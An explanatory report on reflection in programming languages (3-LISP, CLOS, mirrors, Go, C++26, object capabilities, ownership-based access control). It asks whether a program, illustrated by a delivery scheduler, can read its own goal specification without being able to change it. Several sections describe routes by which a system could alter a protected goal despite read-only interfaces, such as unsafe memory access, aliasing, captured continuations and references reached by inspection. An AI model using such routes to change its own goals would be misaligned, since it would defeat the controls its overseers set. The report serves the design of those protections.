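# Can a system be allowed to inspect its own workings yet barred from changing its goals?

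## What does it mean for a program to inspect or change itself?

In computer science, reflection is the ability of a program to treat its own structure, its own state, or the rules by which a machine runs it as data. Most programs do not do this. Payroll software, for example, works on salaries. The program's text sits in the same memory as the salaries, along with a record of how far the machine has got in running it, but the program cannot access either. A reflective program can look up which of its own procedures is running, and in some languages it can rewrite that procedure and continue.

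Take a delivery scheduler, a program that decides the order in which a van visits its customers. Its goal specification is a stored line of text, "score = minus total minutes late". Its evaluator is the code that applies this line to a proposed plan and returns a number. Its planner proposes plans and keeps the one with the highest score. If plan A would make the deliveries 10 minutes late in total and plan B would make them 25 minutes late, the plans score -10 and -25, so the planner picks A.

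So far this is an ordinary program. Adding a reader would let the scheduler call up its own goal specification, evaluator and planner, and process them just as it processes addresses and traffic reports. It could then print the rule that ranked A above B for a puzzled dispatcher, or search its planner for the slowest step.

### A description with consequences

Brian Cantwell Smith's MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), was the first full treatment of the idea. Smith traces the idea to the summer of 1976, when he tried, as an exercise, to describe the language KRL in KRL itself. He abandoned the exercise but kept the idea. The thesis works it out for LISP, a family of languages in which programs take the form of data that other programs can handle, and develops a new dialect, 3-LISP.

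Smith complained that nearly all existing languages let a program reach only its data. LISP and SNOBOL also let it examine and build pieces of program text, but no high-level language gave it access to the process running that text. A program therefore could not find out what had caused the current procedure to start, or how long it had spent on the current problem. A running program consists of the structures in that process, but this does not give it access to them, just as having a shutter does not let a camera photograph it.

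Smith's proposal starts from the view, then common in artificial intelligence, that a program reasons about the world by manipulating representations of it. Smith was sceptical of this view, and 3-LISP runs whether or not it is true. If it is true, a program could reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own operations and structures, so the task is to give the program a description of itself.

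A program's description of itself must also be connected to what the program does, so that each can affect the other. Any general-purpose computer can run a simulation of itself, but the simulation doesn't change how the computer behaves. Smith gives the example of capsizing in a canoe and working out that he should have leaned downstream when leaving an eddy. He needs some memory of what he was doing just before he capsized to work this out, and the insight is useful only if he leans downstream next time. Smith argues that programmers can't add this two-way connection to a language later by writing more programs in it, and that the designer has to build it into the language's core.

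Smith calls this link causal connection. Five years later Pattie Maes, in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, stated it as a condition that applies to languages of any type. A system is causally connected to its subject matter when a change in either the subject matter or the system's internal picture of it causes a matching change in the other. In her example of a program that steers a robot arm, the stored position changes if somebody pushes the arm, and the arm moves if the program changes the stored position. A reflective system's subject matter includes itself, so this connection means that its picture of itself is always accurate and its behaviour always matches that picture.

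Suppose an engineer copies the scheduler's goal specification into a manual, and the reader returns the page from the manual. That page goes out of date when someone edits the rule, and editing the page doesn't change where the van goes. If the reader instead returns the very text the evaluator runs, that text cannot be out of date, and editing it changes the scores.

Maes found that almost all the reflective languages of her day got their causal connection by using a meta-circular interpreter, which is written in the same language it interprets and is actually used to run that language. Because the program's description of itself is also what runs the program, no one has to keep two versions consistent. The alternative is to write the self-description as a separate set of statements, for instance that a computation must stay within some time limit, and have the interpreter work out how to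 satisfy them. Maes thought it an open question how far that could work.

An easy way to give a program an accurate view of itself is to let it access its actual workings instead of a copy. But that direct access also lets the program's edits take effect, so a designer who wants it to read without writing has to do something extra to stop the edits.

Maes also distinguishes the two levels that later work relies on. At the base level the program does its ordinary work, which for the scheduler means handling addresses, traffic and plans. The meta level represents or runs that program. The two are easy to confuse. Maes notes that in some early object-oriented languages, an object standing for a book might have a slot labelled "Author", and nobody could tell whether it held the author of the book or the programmer who had written the object. Keeping the levels apart also has practical benefits.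 A programmer who wants to trace which rules a system applies can add one rule at the meta level instead of changing every rule at the base level.

### Taking the state out and putting it back

An interpreter carries out another program's text step by step, so it has to keep track of that program's state. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) models an interpreter with three registers. The first holds the expression it is working on. The second holds the environment, a record of what each name currently stands for. The third holds the continuation, all the work that remains once the current expression has produced its answer.

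In reification, the interpreter packages the contents of these registers as ordinary data and passes them to the program. In the reverse step, the interpreter loads the registers with an expression, an environment and a continuation that the program holds as data, and continues from there. Wand and Friedman describe the two steps as converting program into data and data into program.

The names need some care. Wand and Friedman call the reverse step "reflection", the word Smith had used for the whole subject. Jim des Rivieres (1984), in *Comments on a Draft of "Reification"*, had run into the same trouble with an earlier paper by the pair, and spoke of absorption instead. Éric Tanter, in *Reflection and Open Implementations*, a later survey of the field, records that usage, and it is the clearer one. (Smith himself uses "absorbed" for something else, namely state that stays in the background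 and out of the program's reach.)

A small example from Wand and Friedman includes both steps. They want a new type of expression, add-immediate, which adds a fixed number to the value of another expression. One such expression is (add-immediate x 3), where x stands for 4.

1. The interpreter reaches the expression and reifies its state. The program receives the list (x 3), the environment in which x is 4, and the continuation that is waiting for a result.
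2. The program picks out x and sends it back to the interpreter, along with the old environment and a new continuation: add 3, then pass the sum to whatever was waiting. This is absorption.
3. The interpreter looks up x and finds 4. The new continuation adds 3, and the answer is 7.

The programmer has in effect added a line to the interpreter from inside a program that the interpreter was running.

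If a language could perform step 1 but not step 2, a program written in it could still print what x stands for or list the outstanding work, but it could not load anything back. Introspection, the part of reflection that only reads, therefore needs reification but not absorption.

Des Rivieres points to a further difference between inspection and change. While a program examines its reified state, the interpreter is still running that program and so building up new state. Inspection alone does not force a choice between the old state and the new. But when the program later has the interpreter absorb the old state, perhaps with changes, the interpreter usually cannot keep both. The only practical option is to discard what it has built up in the meantime, so absorption is an abrupt and irreversible jump.

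Smith considered a design that would have separated reading from writing with two basic operations. GET-STATE would return the current environment and continuation, and SET-STATE would install new ones. Omitting SET-STATE might seem enough to make the language safely read-only.

Smith rejected the pair because the code doing the examining was part of the computation being examined, so the continuation it received was the one waiting for GET-STATE's own answer. His objection was not about safety. He gives a short program that calls GET-STATE, prints the environment, and then calls the continuation it received with two arbitrary words. This runs the printing step again, but now it prints the first word instead of the environment. The program then tries to call the second word as a continuation and stops with a type error.

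This program does not contain SET-STATE, yet it returned the computation to an earlier point by calling the continuation, which it had received as a working procedure. Withholding absorption therefore gives read-only access only when reification returns inert things, such as a copied list of names and values, rather than a continuation that the program can call.

Smith's remedy was to run the examining code at the level of the interpreter rather than the program. Repeating this arrangement gives 3-LISP its tower of interpreters. With that in place, he could define GET-STATE and SET-STATE in a few lines each. The remedy was never meant to restrict what the examining code can do, and a reflective procedure in 3-LISP can freely control the processing of the level below.

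The designer of a reflective language chooses which parts of a program to reify, and so how much of itself the program can read. Smith distinguishes languages that reify only the environment, those that also reify the continuation, and those that reify the whole field of data structures too. 3-LISP is of the second kind. No design can expose everything at once, because the inspecting code has its own environment and continuation, which stay hidden while it runs. A further step can expose those, but that step has its own hidden environment and continuation. Tanter reports that no reflective system can reify strictly all of its parts. This limit is less of an obstacle for the scheduler, because its goal specification, evaluator and planner are finite texts, and "reading everything" can mean that the reader will return any part of them on request.

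### Reading, rewriting and reinterpreting

Tanter compares introspection to read access in a file system, and the comparison holds up well in practice. In Smalltalk, for example, nearly everything is an object that a program can query. Oscar Nierstrasz's university lectures, *Reflection*, use the example of a Smalltalk point with coordinates 10 and 3. One operation returns the value of x, which is 10, even though x is supposed to be private to the point. Another sets x to 33. Only the first operation is introspection. Nierstrasz adds that most languages let a program query a running system in some way, but few let it change the system. Java programs, for example, can inspect classes and call the methods they find, but cannot compile new methods without special measures.

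The vocabulary for writing, in which a program changes itself, is less settled. Bobrow, Gabriel and White offered a definition in 1993 that Nierstrasz and others repeat, and that Demers and Malenfant (1995) quote in full in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*. In that definition, "intercession" covers all writing, both a program's changes to its own running state and its changes to how it is interpreted or what it means. These are rather different acts, and a question about goals is better served by a name for each. Here, self-modification means a change that a program makes to its own structure or state. Intercession, more narrowly than in the 1993 definition, means a change to how the program is interpreted, so that the same text behaves differently.

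The scheduler can go wrong through either self-modification or intercession. In self-modification, it might delete the word "minus" from its goal specification. Plan A would then score 10 and plan B 25, so the planner, which still keeps the highest score, would pick B, and the customers would wait an extra quarter of an hour. In intercession, the scheduler might leave the text of its goal specification, evaluator and planner alone but change the language's rule for "minus" so that the operation no longer flips the sign of a number. The scores would again be 10 and 25, and the planner would again pick B, but the reader, which returns those three texts, would return exactly what it returned before.

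Tanter separates structural reflection, which concerns the program as written, from behavioural reflection, which concerns the program as it runs. He notes that a program may have read or write access to either. A scheduler that could observe its evaluator running would detect the change, because the evaluator would return 10 for plan A where it used to return -10.

Some changes leave the goal intact. The scheduler might rewrite its planner to search the same plans in half the time. This is self-modification as much as deleting "minus" is, yet plan A still scores -10 and plan B still scores -25, so the planner still picks A. A ban on all self-modification would prevent the faster planner as well as the corrupted goal, and by itself it would not prevent the altered rule for "minus". The goal is what has to stay fixed, and the open question is whether the scheduler can be allowed to read everything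 without anything it does altering that goal.

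## Can reading be separated from writing in a reflective language?

Five years before Smith's thesis, military computer security had a rule for granting read access without write access. Kenneth Biba set it out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Earlier work had mostly dealt with who may read secrets, but Biba was worried about sabotage. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs consult it, but in a national emergency the military's logistics programs depend on it being right. It should therefore be "observable by everyone" and "modifiable by no one", and a single security level can't achieve both.

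Biba's solution gives an integrity level to every subject (an active program) and every object (a passive store of information). He offers several policies, and the one he recommends, strict integrity, has three rules:

- A subject s may observe an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), where il stands for the integrity level.
- A subject s may modify an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- A subject may invoke another subject, meaning ask it to do something, only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

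Suppose the delivery scheduler has level 1 and its goal specification has level 2. Reading the specification requires 1 ≤ 2, so the scheduler may read it. Writing to it requires 2 ≤ 1, which is false, so the scheduler may not change it. If the levels were equal, both tests would pass and the scheduler could rewrite its goal.

The first rule also stops high-level programs from reading low-level data, because that data could influence what they write. Suppose a maintenance program at level 2 edits the goal specification and takes suggestions from a file at level 1. The scheduler could write "delete the word minus" in that file and get its goal changed without editing the specification itself. Under strict integrity the maintenance program can't read the file. Biba proves that this protection holds for a chain of any length. At each link a subject reads one object and writes to the next, so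 the next object's level is at most the subject's, which is at most the previous object's. The level never rises along the chain, so information that starts at level 1 can't reach the goal specification.

The drawback of strict integrity is that high-level programs can read very little. An evaluator running as a subject at level 2, for example, could not look at the scheduler's plans. But Biba counts running a stored program's instructions as observing them, so the scheduler may instead fetch the evaluator's text from level 2 and run it at level 1. Where strict integrity is too cumbersome, Biba suggests a "ring" policy, which still bans writing upwards but lets subjects read anything. High-level programs must then check for themselves that what they read is sound, and the maintenance program would be exposed again.

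Biba's rules protect a goal only if it is stored separately from the program that pursues it. If the computer can only control access to whole files, the goal specification needs its own file. The scheduler may represent its goal specification as part of itself, but the access rules have to treat it as a separate object. Biba designed his policies to stop one subsystem from tampering with another. He classes self-modifying code as an internal threat and leaves it to program verification, which means proving in advance that the code behaves properly. His rules also protect a badly written goal as firmly as a good one, since integrity in his sense only means keeping to the original standard.

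So there is no contradiction in letting a program read something it can't write. But Biba's subjects and objects were processes and files on a mainframe. In a reflective language, a program reads the classes and procedures that make it run, and a designer has to decide which operations on them count as reading.

### Calls that report and calls that change

The Common Lisp Object System (CLOS) sorts its reflective operations in roughly this way. A class describes a type of object, such as a delivery plan, and an object's slots hold its values, such as the minutes late. A generic function is an operation, such as "score", that may have several methods, each a piece of code for particular classes of argument. LispWorks' *Concepts* explains that CLOS represents all of these as objects too, called metaobjects, and that the language's behaviour comes from theirs. A program can examine or replace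 metaobjects through an interface called the metaobject protocol.

An object-orientation FAQ reproduced on C2 Wiki's *On Reflection* divides a reflective interface into an introspective protocol, which is read-only, and an intercessory protocol, which allows writing and covers both self-modification and intercession. CLISP's *Meta-Object Protocol*, the manual for one version of Lisp, makes the same division, listing most of the reporting functions under "Introspection" and functions that alter behaviour under "Customization".

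The specification in LispWorks' *Generic Functions and Methods Dictionary* shows what each side can do. Suppose a programmer writes the scheduler in CLOS, with "score" as a generic function:

- The function generic-function-methods returns the methods that "score" currently has. This is introspection.
- The function add-method attaches a new method to "score". If "score" already has a method of the same type for the same classes, CLOS removes the old one first, so a single call could replace the scheduler's way of scoring plans. This is self-modification.
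- CLOS itself calls compute-applicable-methods to work out which methods fit the arguments. A programmer can supply a different version for a new type of generic function, and the same methods would then run in different circumstances. This is intercession.

Programmers wanted to be able to change how a language works for practical reasons. *Metaobject Protocols* (Kiczales, Ashley and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a class "person" with a thousand slots, of which any one person uses only a few. Setting aside space for every slot wastes memory. In the paper's simplified protocol, the programmer can replace the operations that create an object, read a slot and write a slot with versions that store only the slots in use, without changing the rest of the program. But anyone who can replace the operation that reads a slot can also make it return a number that isn't in the slot, as with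 the altered rule for "minus".

CLOS separates reading from writing more in its documentation than in what it lets programs do. A program that can call generic-function-methods can normally call add-method as well. Many of the reading functions return a list, and the specification states that the results are "undefined" if a program changes that list. An implementation may therefore return its own working list, which a careless program can damage even though it called a function meant only for reading.

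Drawing a firmer line turned out to be hard. The group that designed CLOS left the metaobject protocol out of the standard, and Gabriel (2010), in *A Review of The Art of the Metaobject Protocol*, attributes this partly to the difficulty of working out what to allow and what to restrict. If CLOS is written in CLOS, a program that changes the language too much may stop the very thing that is running it. (Another reason was speed, since implementers need to know which parts of the language will stay put.)

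### Putting reflection in a separate object

In CLOS, Smalltalk and Java, a program can get an ordinary object's class directly from the object, then use the class for reflection. In *Mirrors*, Bracha and Ungar (2004) argue for removing reflective operations from ordinary objects. In their design, a program examines a car object by passing it to a separate reflection service, which returns a mirror that the program uses for all further inspection. The idea comes from Self, a language in which programs create objects by copying other objects instead of instantiating classes.

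Bracha and Ungar admit that this looks like a small rearrangement. They justify it with three principles, each relevant to whether a designer can let a program read itself without letting it modify itself.

Under the principle of *encapsulation*, a program that uses reflection should not depend on how the reflective system works inside. One example is a class browser, a tool for looking through a program's classes, that someone later wants to use on a remote machine. Java's standard reflection facility ties the browser to particular built-in classes, so nobody can substitute a version that fetches the information over a network. The Java Debug Interface, which Java's makers designed for inspecting one program from another, specifies only what information a mirror (the object that carries out reflection) must provide. Anyone can then substitute a different mirror that provides the same information,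 including one without writing operations.

*Stratification* means keeping the meta level separate from the base level. In Smalltalk-80, which isn't stratified in this way, a program sends messages to a class both to create objects and to add or remove methods. A designer therefore can't take away the program's access to the class without also taking away the program's ability to create objects. Strongtalk, a version of Smalltalk with mirrors, puts the editing operations on a class's mirror. If a program contains no reference to the reflection service, a developer can safely remove the service and can add it back while the program runs.

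Ungar was then developing Klein, a system for running Self programs that had no reflective facilities of its own. He debugged it from a separate process, using mirrors that exchanged messages with it, so the program that read Klein was entirely outside it.

The third principle, *ontological correspondence*, is that mirrors should match the structure of the language. Every construct in the language should have its mirror, and mirrors of a program's text should be separable from mirrors of the running program. A program can read only the constructs that have mirrors. Most of the mirror systems that Bracha and Ungar examined stop at whole methods and can't show the statements inside. Such a mirror could show that the scheduler has a method called "score", but not that the method contains the word "minus". Many implementers left this feature out because the source text may not be available when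 the program runs, not because they wanted to keep a program from writing.

In a March 2010 blog post, Bracha explained what this means for security. When reflection is kept in separate objects, it becomes a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and gives the right to use it. A program that never receives the object that makes mirrors cannot reflect at all. Bracha adds that a designer can hand out weaker mirrors, such as ones that show a program only its own code or ones that do not let it change code. The scheduler needs a weaker mirror, because with no mirror it could not see its own goal.

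Bracha warned in the same post that nobody had really used mirrors for security, and that a working interface had "yet to be demonstrated". A reader objected that a mirror able to look inside any object could also be used to take whatever powers that object held. Bracha agreed that unrestricted mirrors would mean a complete loss of security. He said most programs should get only limited mirrors of selected objects, and called the precise design "a real challenge".

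The line between the levels is not always clear either. When a program prints a list as "A List containing (a Car, a Truck)", the words "A List" come from the name of the class, which belongs to the meta level, while the rest comes from going through the list, which is an ordinary operation. Bracha and Ungar concede that mirrors are a nuisance in such cases. This matters little for the scheduler, because printing the goal specification only reads it, whichever level the printing belongs to.

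### What existing systems allow

Bracha and Ungar compare six systems. They define introspection and intercession much as this report does, but they use "self-modification" to mean a program changing its own structure, such as adding a method to a class, not just storing a new value in an object.

| System | Introspection | Self-modification | Intercession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java core reflection | Yes | No | No |
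| Java Debug Interface | Yes | Limited | No |
| Strongtalk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smalltalk | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| Self | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| CLOS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six systems allow introspection, but they differ in what else they allow. Java core reflection offers only introspection, so a widely used language had already separated reading from writing by 2004. Bracha and Ungar also describe the reflection facilities of C# and Oberon-2, which likewise lack self-modification and intercession. Whether a system has mirrors doesn't determine whether it is read-only. Strongtalk and Self have mirrors and allow self-modification, while Java core reflection has no mirrors and doesn't allow it.

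Bracha and Ungar list the missing powers as work still to do, not as a safety feature, and their ideal system would support all three columns. The Java Debug Interface's entry is "Limited" because its design allows self-modification but actual implementations restrict it. Programs can query the interface to find out which operations a given implementation supports, so they can detect a weaker mirror before relying on it.

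The scheduler is less protected than the "No" for Java suggests. Java core reflection can't rewrite the evaluator's code, but it can store new values in an object's fields, sometimes even fields declared final. If the evaluator reads "score = minus total minutes late" from a field, changing that text changes the goal without changing the program's structure. Protecting a goal stored as data therefore requires a rule that restricts changes to values.

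Go, a language that Google developed, separates reading from writing for some fields. A Go program consists of packages, and code in one package can't refer by name to another package's unexported fields. Through Go's reflection package, reflect, it can read those fields but not set them. YourBasic's *Access private fields with reflection* gives an example using Go's standard list type, which stores its length in an unexported field. A program puts two items in a list, finds the length field through reflection, and correctly reads 2. When it then tries to set the length to 3, it stops with an error.

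Before changing a value, a program can check whether it may do so by calling CanSet, a function Cox documents in *reflect*. CanSet returns true only if the program has reached the place where the value is stored, rather than a copy, and did not go through an unexported field to get there. So the permission depends on the route as well as on the value. Code inside the list package changes the same number every time somebody adds an item.

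Ian Lance Taylor, one of Go's developers, explained why reflection can't set unexported fields in reply to a question from feilengcui008 (2017), *Is there some way to set value for unexported nil ptr field*. If it could, any package could use reflection to bypass name hiding in any other package, and hiding names would be much less useful. Taylor also noted on Go's issue tracker that the restriction is consistent with the language, since ordinary code in another package can't set such a field either.

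A programmer could apply this to the scheduler by putting the goal specification in an unexported field of its own package and the planner in another package. The planner could then use reflect to read the text "score = minus total minutes late", but trying to delete "minus" that way would stop the program. This is close to Biba's ring policy, except that there are only two levels, defined by the programmer's package boundaries rather than by the military.

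### Reading before the program runs

C++, by contrast, confines reflection to compile time, when the compiler turns source text into a runnable program. The C++ standards committee adopted a group of reflection proposals in June 2025 (Sutter, *Trip report*, 2025) and voted to send the whole C++26 standard to publication on 28 March 2026 (wro.cpp, *C++26 is done*, 2026).

Most of the functions that twigslot (2026) lists return information about a program, such as the members of a class, the type of a variable, or the classes on which another class builds. By default the results include only the members that the calling code has permission to use, but a programmer can lift this limit, for example to save an object's private data to a file. wro.cpp's *April 2026 roundup* (2026) reports that Glaze, a library for handling JSON data, already uses the new facility and supports private members.

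Zalewski (2026), in *C++26 static reflection*, describes C++26 reflection as primarily a tool for introspection, with two features that together let a program generate code: annotations, which are notes that a programmer attaches to parts of the source, and define_aggregate, a function that creates new types. WG21's *Reflection for C++26*, the main proposal, states that define_aggregate can create only simple types and is much weaker than a general ability to insert code.

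Even so, define_aggregate divided the committee. In February 2025 its language design group voted on whether to split the function out of the proposal. WG21 recorded 14 votes in favour, 19 against and 8 neutral. There was no consensus, so the function stayed in. The group then approved the proposal by 32 votes to none, with one neutral.

Creating a new type is less powerful than rewriting an old one. If the scheduler's source code used define_aggregate to make a new type of plan, its existing evaluator would still score plans A and B at -10 and -25. C++ also has splicing, which turns a description obtained by reflection back into a piece of program. Code can use splicing to access a described field in an actual object and, if the field isn't constant, assign to it. Reflection queries therefore change nothing themselves, but the compiler can build their results into a program that makes changes.

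Compile-time reflection also limits what can be read. The scheduler's programmer could use it to learn that the evaluator has a field called "goal" that holds text. If the scheduler loads that text from a file when it starts, the text isn't available to the compiler, so compile-time reflection can't report it. Bracha and Ungar distinguish a program's source text from the running program, and C++26 can show the scheduler's source text in some detail but none of its state while it runs. Reading the goal currently in force requires reflection that works at run time, as Go's does.

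### Other ways to reach the same data

These designs show that a language can allow reading through an interface without allowing writing through it. The data may still be open to change, because each restriction applies to one interface and a program usually has several.

Go includes a package called unsafe that gives direct access to memory, and a comparison library by the Go developers (2017) uses it to get read and write access to unexported fields. The reflect package's rule against writing to those fields still works as documented, but it doesn't apply to unsafe. Even without unsafe, the package that owns the goal specification might contain an ordinary function for updating it, which the planner could call without using reflection.

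A program may also be able to get around a read-only restriction through the level beneath the language. Many languages run on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer and has its own simpler instructions. Bracha and Ungar warn that a reflective interface to the virtual machine may not preserve the rules of the language above it, which can cause security problems, so they want separate mirrors for each level. A designer who gives the scheduler a read-only mirror at the language level would also have to check what the scheduler can reach in the virtual machine.

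Biba's model is stricter here because it starts from a reference monitor, the part of a computer system that decides whether to allow each access. The monitor must check every access by every subject and be safe from tampering, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the policy. Biba's proof that low-level information can't reach a high-level object depends on the monitor catching every read and write. Go's reflect package checks only the accesses that go through it, so it is not a reference monitor.

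Names need protecting as well. In the file system that Biba worked with, a program finds a file by following a path through directories. Someone who can rename a directory can make the path lead to a different file, so Biba requires every directory on the path to have at least the file's integrity level. If the scheduler could rename the directory that holds its goal specification and put another in its place, the evaluator would load the substitute even though the original text was unchanged.

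The opposite problem arises when two names refer to the same thing. Biba assumes that each data object in the protected core of the system has its own place in memory. He notes that the conditions behind the original proof may no longer hold if a working area that a program may write to overlaps with an area that it may only read. If the scheduler's working area overlapped with the goal specification, the scheduler could change the goal specification by writing to its working area, and every check would still pass.

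## Why can looking at a live object give the power to change it?

Overlapping memory areas were a fault that designers could prevent on Biba's mainframe, but sharing is normal in object-oriented languages. An object's fields mostly hold references to other objects, and many fields can refer to the same object. So what a program gets by reading a field depends on what the field holds.

If the field holds the number 10, the program gets a copy of the number, and adding 5 to that copy leaves the field at 10. If the field holds a reference to an object, the program gets a reference to the same object and can call its operations, including any that change it. Reading the field changes nothing, but it lets the program change an object that it couldn't change before.

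Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, separates data from everything else. Data, such as the number 7, can't change, so it "provides only information, not access". A reference to anything else is a capability, because whoever holds it can act on the object.

*Joe-E*, a 2010 paper by Mettler, Wagner and Close on a more secure version of Java, gives the example of a log. The log keeps its text in a private field, as an editable text object called a StringBuilder, and its only operation adds text at the end. Other code should therefore be able to add entries but never remove them. But Java's reflection can ignore the label "private". Code that holds the log can use reflection to read the field and get the StringBuilder itself, which it can then edit freely.

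The same could happen to the delivery scheduler. If the evaluator keeps "score = minus total minutes late" in a StringBuilder, a reader that returns that object also lets the scheduler delete "minus", even though the reader has no writing operation. If the evaluator keeps the rule in a Java String, which can't change after it's created, the same reader lets the scheduler see the rule but not edit it.

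### From one object to all the others

*Adaptability and Encapsulation in Dynamically-Typed Languages* (Teruel, 2016) gives an example with two "person" objects, Alice and Bob, each with a private wallet object. Alice has a reference to Bob. If she asks him for payment, Bob's code takes some coins out of his wallet and gives them to her, but never gives her the wallet itself.

With unrestricted inspection, Alice can read Bob's wallet field and get the wallet. From the wallet she can reach his credit card and read its PIN. She has changed nothing so far, but she can now spend Bob's money. She can also keep going, because each object she reaches has fields that lead to more objects. Teruel notes that Python, Java, Smalltalk and Ruby all have an operation that reads an object's fields like this.

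A program can also reach other objects through classes. In some languages, it can get from any object to its class, and from there to the classes above and below it, until it has reached every class in the system. If classes also list their instances, the program can reach every object.

So withholding the goal specification from the scheduler may achieve little. Suppose the scheduler has only a finished plan, the plan refers to the evaluator that scored it, and the evaluator refers to the goal specification. The scheduler can then get a live reference to its goal in two reads, starting from the plan.

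### The object-capability model

Miller's thesis sets out the object-capability model, in which the references in a program are also its access rules. Objects can affect one another only by sending messages along references that they hold. An ordinary object-oriented language becomes an object-capability language if its designer forbids a few things, such as forged references, direct access to another object's private state, and changeable variables that all objects share. An object can then obtain a capability in three ways:

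- *Introduction*: an object that has references to both Alice and Bob sends Alice a message that includes the reference to Bob.
- *Parenthood*: an object creates another and at first has the only reference to it.
- *Endowment*: an object creates another and gives it some of its own references at birth.

Miller also allows for references that already exist when the analysis starts. Beyond these, he writes, "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no reference links two groups of objects, they can never become linked, because no object can introduce them. To find out what could ever change a goal specification, a programmer can therefore trace the references that lead to it, then check the code of the objects that could pass one on.

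Unrestricted inspection adds a way to obtain a capability that doesn't depend on the code of the object that holds it. Alice gets Bob's wallet although no object passed it to her. As Teruel points out, a reference to Bob would then carry as much power as all the references in the network of objects connected to Bob. The programmer's tracing would no longer rule anything out unless the goal specification had no connection to the rest of the program.

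The model does allow partial access. A capability gives full use of an object, but a programmer can hand out a reference to a go-between instead. Miller describes the caretaker, a go-between proposed by Redell in 1974, which forwards messages to the real object until somebody switches it off. Other go-betweens forward only certain messages. One that forwarded "show the text" but not "replace the text" would give the scheduler read-only access to its goal. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) uses Coq, a program that checks proofs, to verify patterns that protect changeable data in object-capability programs.

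A go-between must hold a reference to the real object, usually in a private field. If the scheduler could inspect the go-between freely, it could read that field and bypass the restriction. Any read-only access through a go-between therefore also depends on limiting reflection.

### Allowing only a little reflection

E, the language in Miller's thesis, and Joe-E, a subset of Java, deal with this by offering very little reflection. According to Teruel, E limits reflection to sending and intercepting messages. A program can send a message whose name it works out while running, and an object can accept messages that its programmer didn't foresee, which is enough to build a caretaker. Joe-E's reflection library covers only the public constructors, fields and methods of public classes.

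Joe-E also closes other routes to the same data. It bans Java's native methods, which can do anything, and allows only unchangeable data in global variables. It also restricts Java's standard library, because the full library lets any code write to any file the Java system can reach, including the one that stores the log. With these rules in place, a reviewer can read just the log class to confirm that nobody can remove log entries, whereas in ordinary Java they would have to read the whole application.

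Mettler and colleagues say that most existing Java code will not be valid Joe-E, and they did not aim to make conversion easy. A program can mix Joe-E and Java, but the Java parts can still break Joe-E's protection and need as much review as before.

A scheduler in Joe-E could read its goal if the goal specification had a public operation that returned the text. But it couldn't read its planner's private fields to find out why a search was slow, unless the planner's programmer had provided a way to do so. Joe-E would therefore protect the goal by limiting how much of itself the scheduler could read.

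### The reflection protection principle

In 2005, De Meuter and colleagues stated a more general rule, the reflection protection principle, for a language called ChitChat. Under this principle, an object exposes no more of itself at the meta level than at the base level unless its own code provides for it. Teruel relaxes the principle slightly so that a program may also list the members it can already use, which helps when the object is unfamiliar.

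The principle allows different things in different languages. Smalltalk objects have private fields and public methods, so a program could use reflection to call any method of another object but not to read its fields. In Java, a program could use reflection to read or write another object's field if ordinary code in the same place could do so.

*A Metaobject Protocol for AmbientTalk based on Mirror Methods* (Standaert, 2006) describes a strict rule, De Meuter's "extreme encapsulation", under which the only thing anyone can do to an object is send it a message. Bracha and Ungar's mirrors break this rule because an outside service supplies them, so the object has no control over whether a program gets a mirror of it. Standaert builds on a proposal by Tanter in which the object supplies the mirror through its own methods.

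Teruel sees two practical problems with letting each object control access to itself. An object usually can't tell which other object is requesting access, so it has to treat them all alike. Programmers also have to write the access rules repeatedly, and may make them so strict that debugging tools stop working or so loose that they protect nothing.

The principle also doesn't separate reading from writing. It ensures that reflection gives a program no new powers. The scheduler may replace the text of its goal specification if the specification has a public operation for doing so, and it can read the text only if there is a public operation for showing it. Teruel points out that the principle even forbids a general read-only go-between, which would have to read the private fields of the object behind it.

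### Ownership

To get some of that power back, Teruel proposes a rule based on how objects are related, which he and his colleagues first presented in *Access Control to Reflection with Object Ownership* (2015). Java's "private" label works by class, so all persons have the same rights over one another, and Alice could still read Bob's wallet field. But Alice's relation to her own wallet differs from her relation to Bob, because she owns the wallet and only refers to Bob.

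Each object has a direct owner, by default the object that created it. An object A owns an object B in any of three cases:

- A and B are the same object.
- A is B's direct owner.
- A owns some object C, and C is B's direct owner.

An object may use any reflective operation on what it owns. The reflection protection principle applies to everything else. Alice can therefore inspect her wallet and the card inside it, and can change how her card behaves, for instance to limit withdrawals while a friend borrows it. She can send Bob messages but can't inspect him.

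Ownership passes down the chain because if A has full reflective power over C, it can rewrite C to do whatever A wants to B. Denying A direct power over B would therefore not protect B. The object at the top of the tree owns all the others, so a developer working from there can monitor the entire program.

Teruel implemented the rule in Pharo, a version of Smalltalk. When one object requests another's metaobject, the system checks whether the requester owns the other object. If it doesn't, the system returns a wrapper that only forwards messages. The wrapper belongs to the object under inspection, so the requester can't open it by reflecting on it.

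This also makes go-betweens safe. In Teruel's example, Bob lends Alice a credit card through a go-between that limits withdrawals. Alice requests the go-between's metaobject, hoping to reach the card through it. Because she doesn't own the go-between, she gets a wrapper and can't bypass the limit.

Programmers need to apply the rule with some care. Many programs use "factories", objects that only create other objects. By default, a factory would own everything it made, and the objects that use what it made would have no reflective power over it. Teruel lets programmers correct this by changing which object becomes the owner, and only an object's existing owners can transfer it later.

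### Protecting a goal from the system that holds it

Teruel's rule protects objects from one another but doesn't limit what an object does to itself. He argues that an object should be able to inspect and alter its own state freely. The object-capability model also allows this, since a reflective operation that affects only the object performing it gives that object no power over others.

This gives the scheduler the power it should be denied. If the scheduler creates its goal specification when it starts, it owns the specification and may delete "minus", just as Bob can do anything to the wallet that is protected from Alice.

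The rule can still protect a goal if the scheduler refers to the goal specification but doesn't own it. Teruel makes the same distinction for a linked list, which owns its nodes (small objects that each point to one item) but only refers to the items. Suppose a separate launcher program creates the goal specification and the evaluator, then creates the scheduler and gives it references to both. The launcher owns all three, and the scheduler owns only itself and whatever it creates. The scheduler can rewrite its planner to search faster, but it can use only the public operations on the goal specification.

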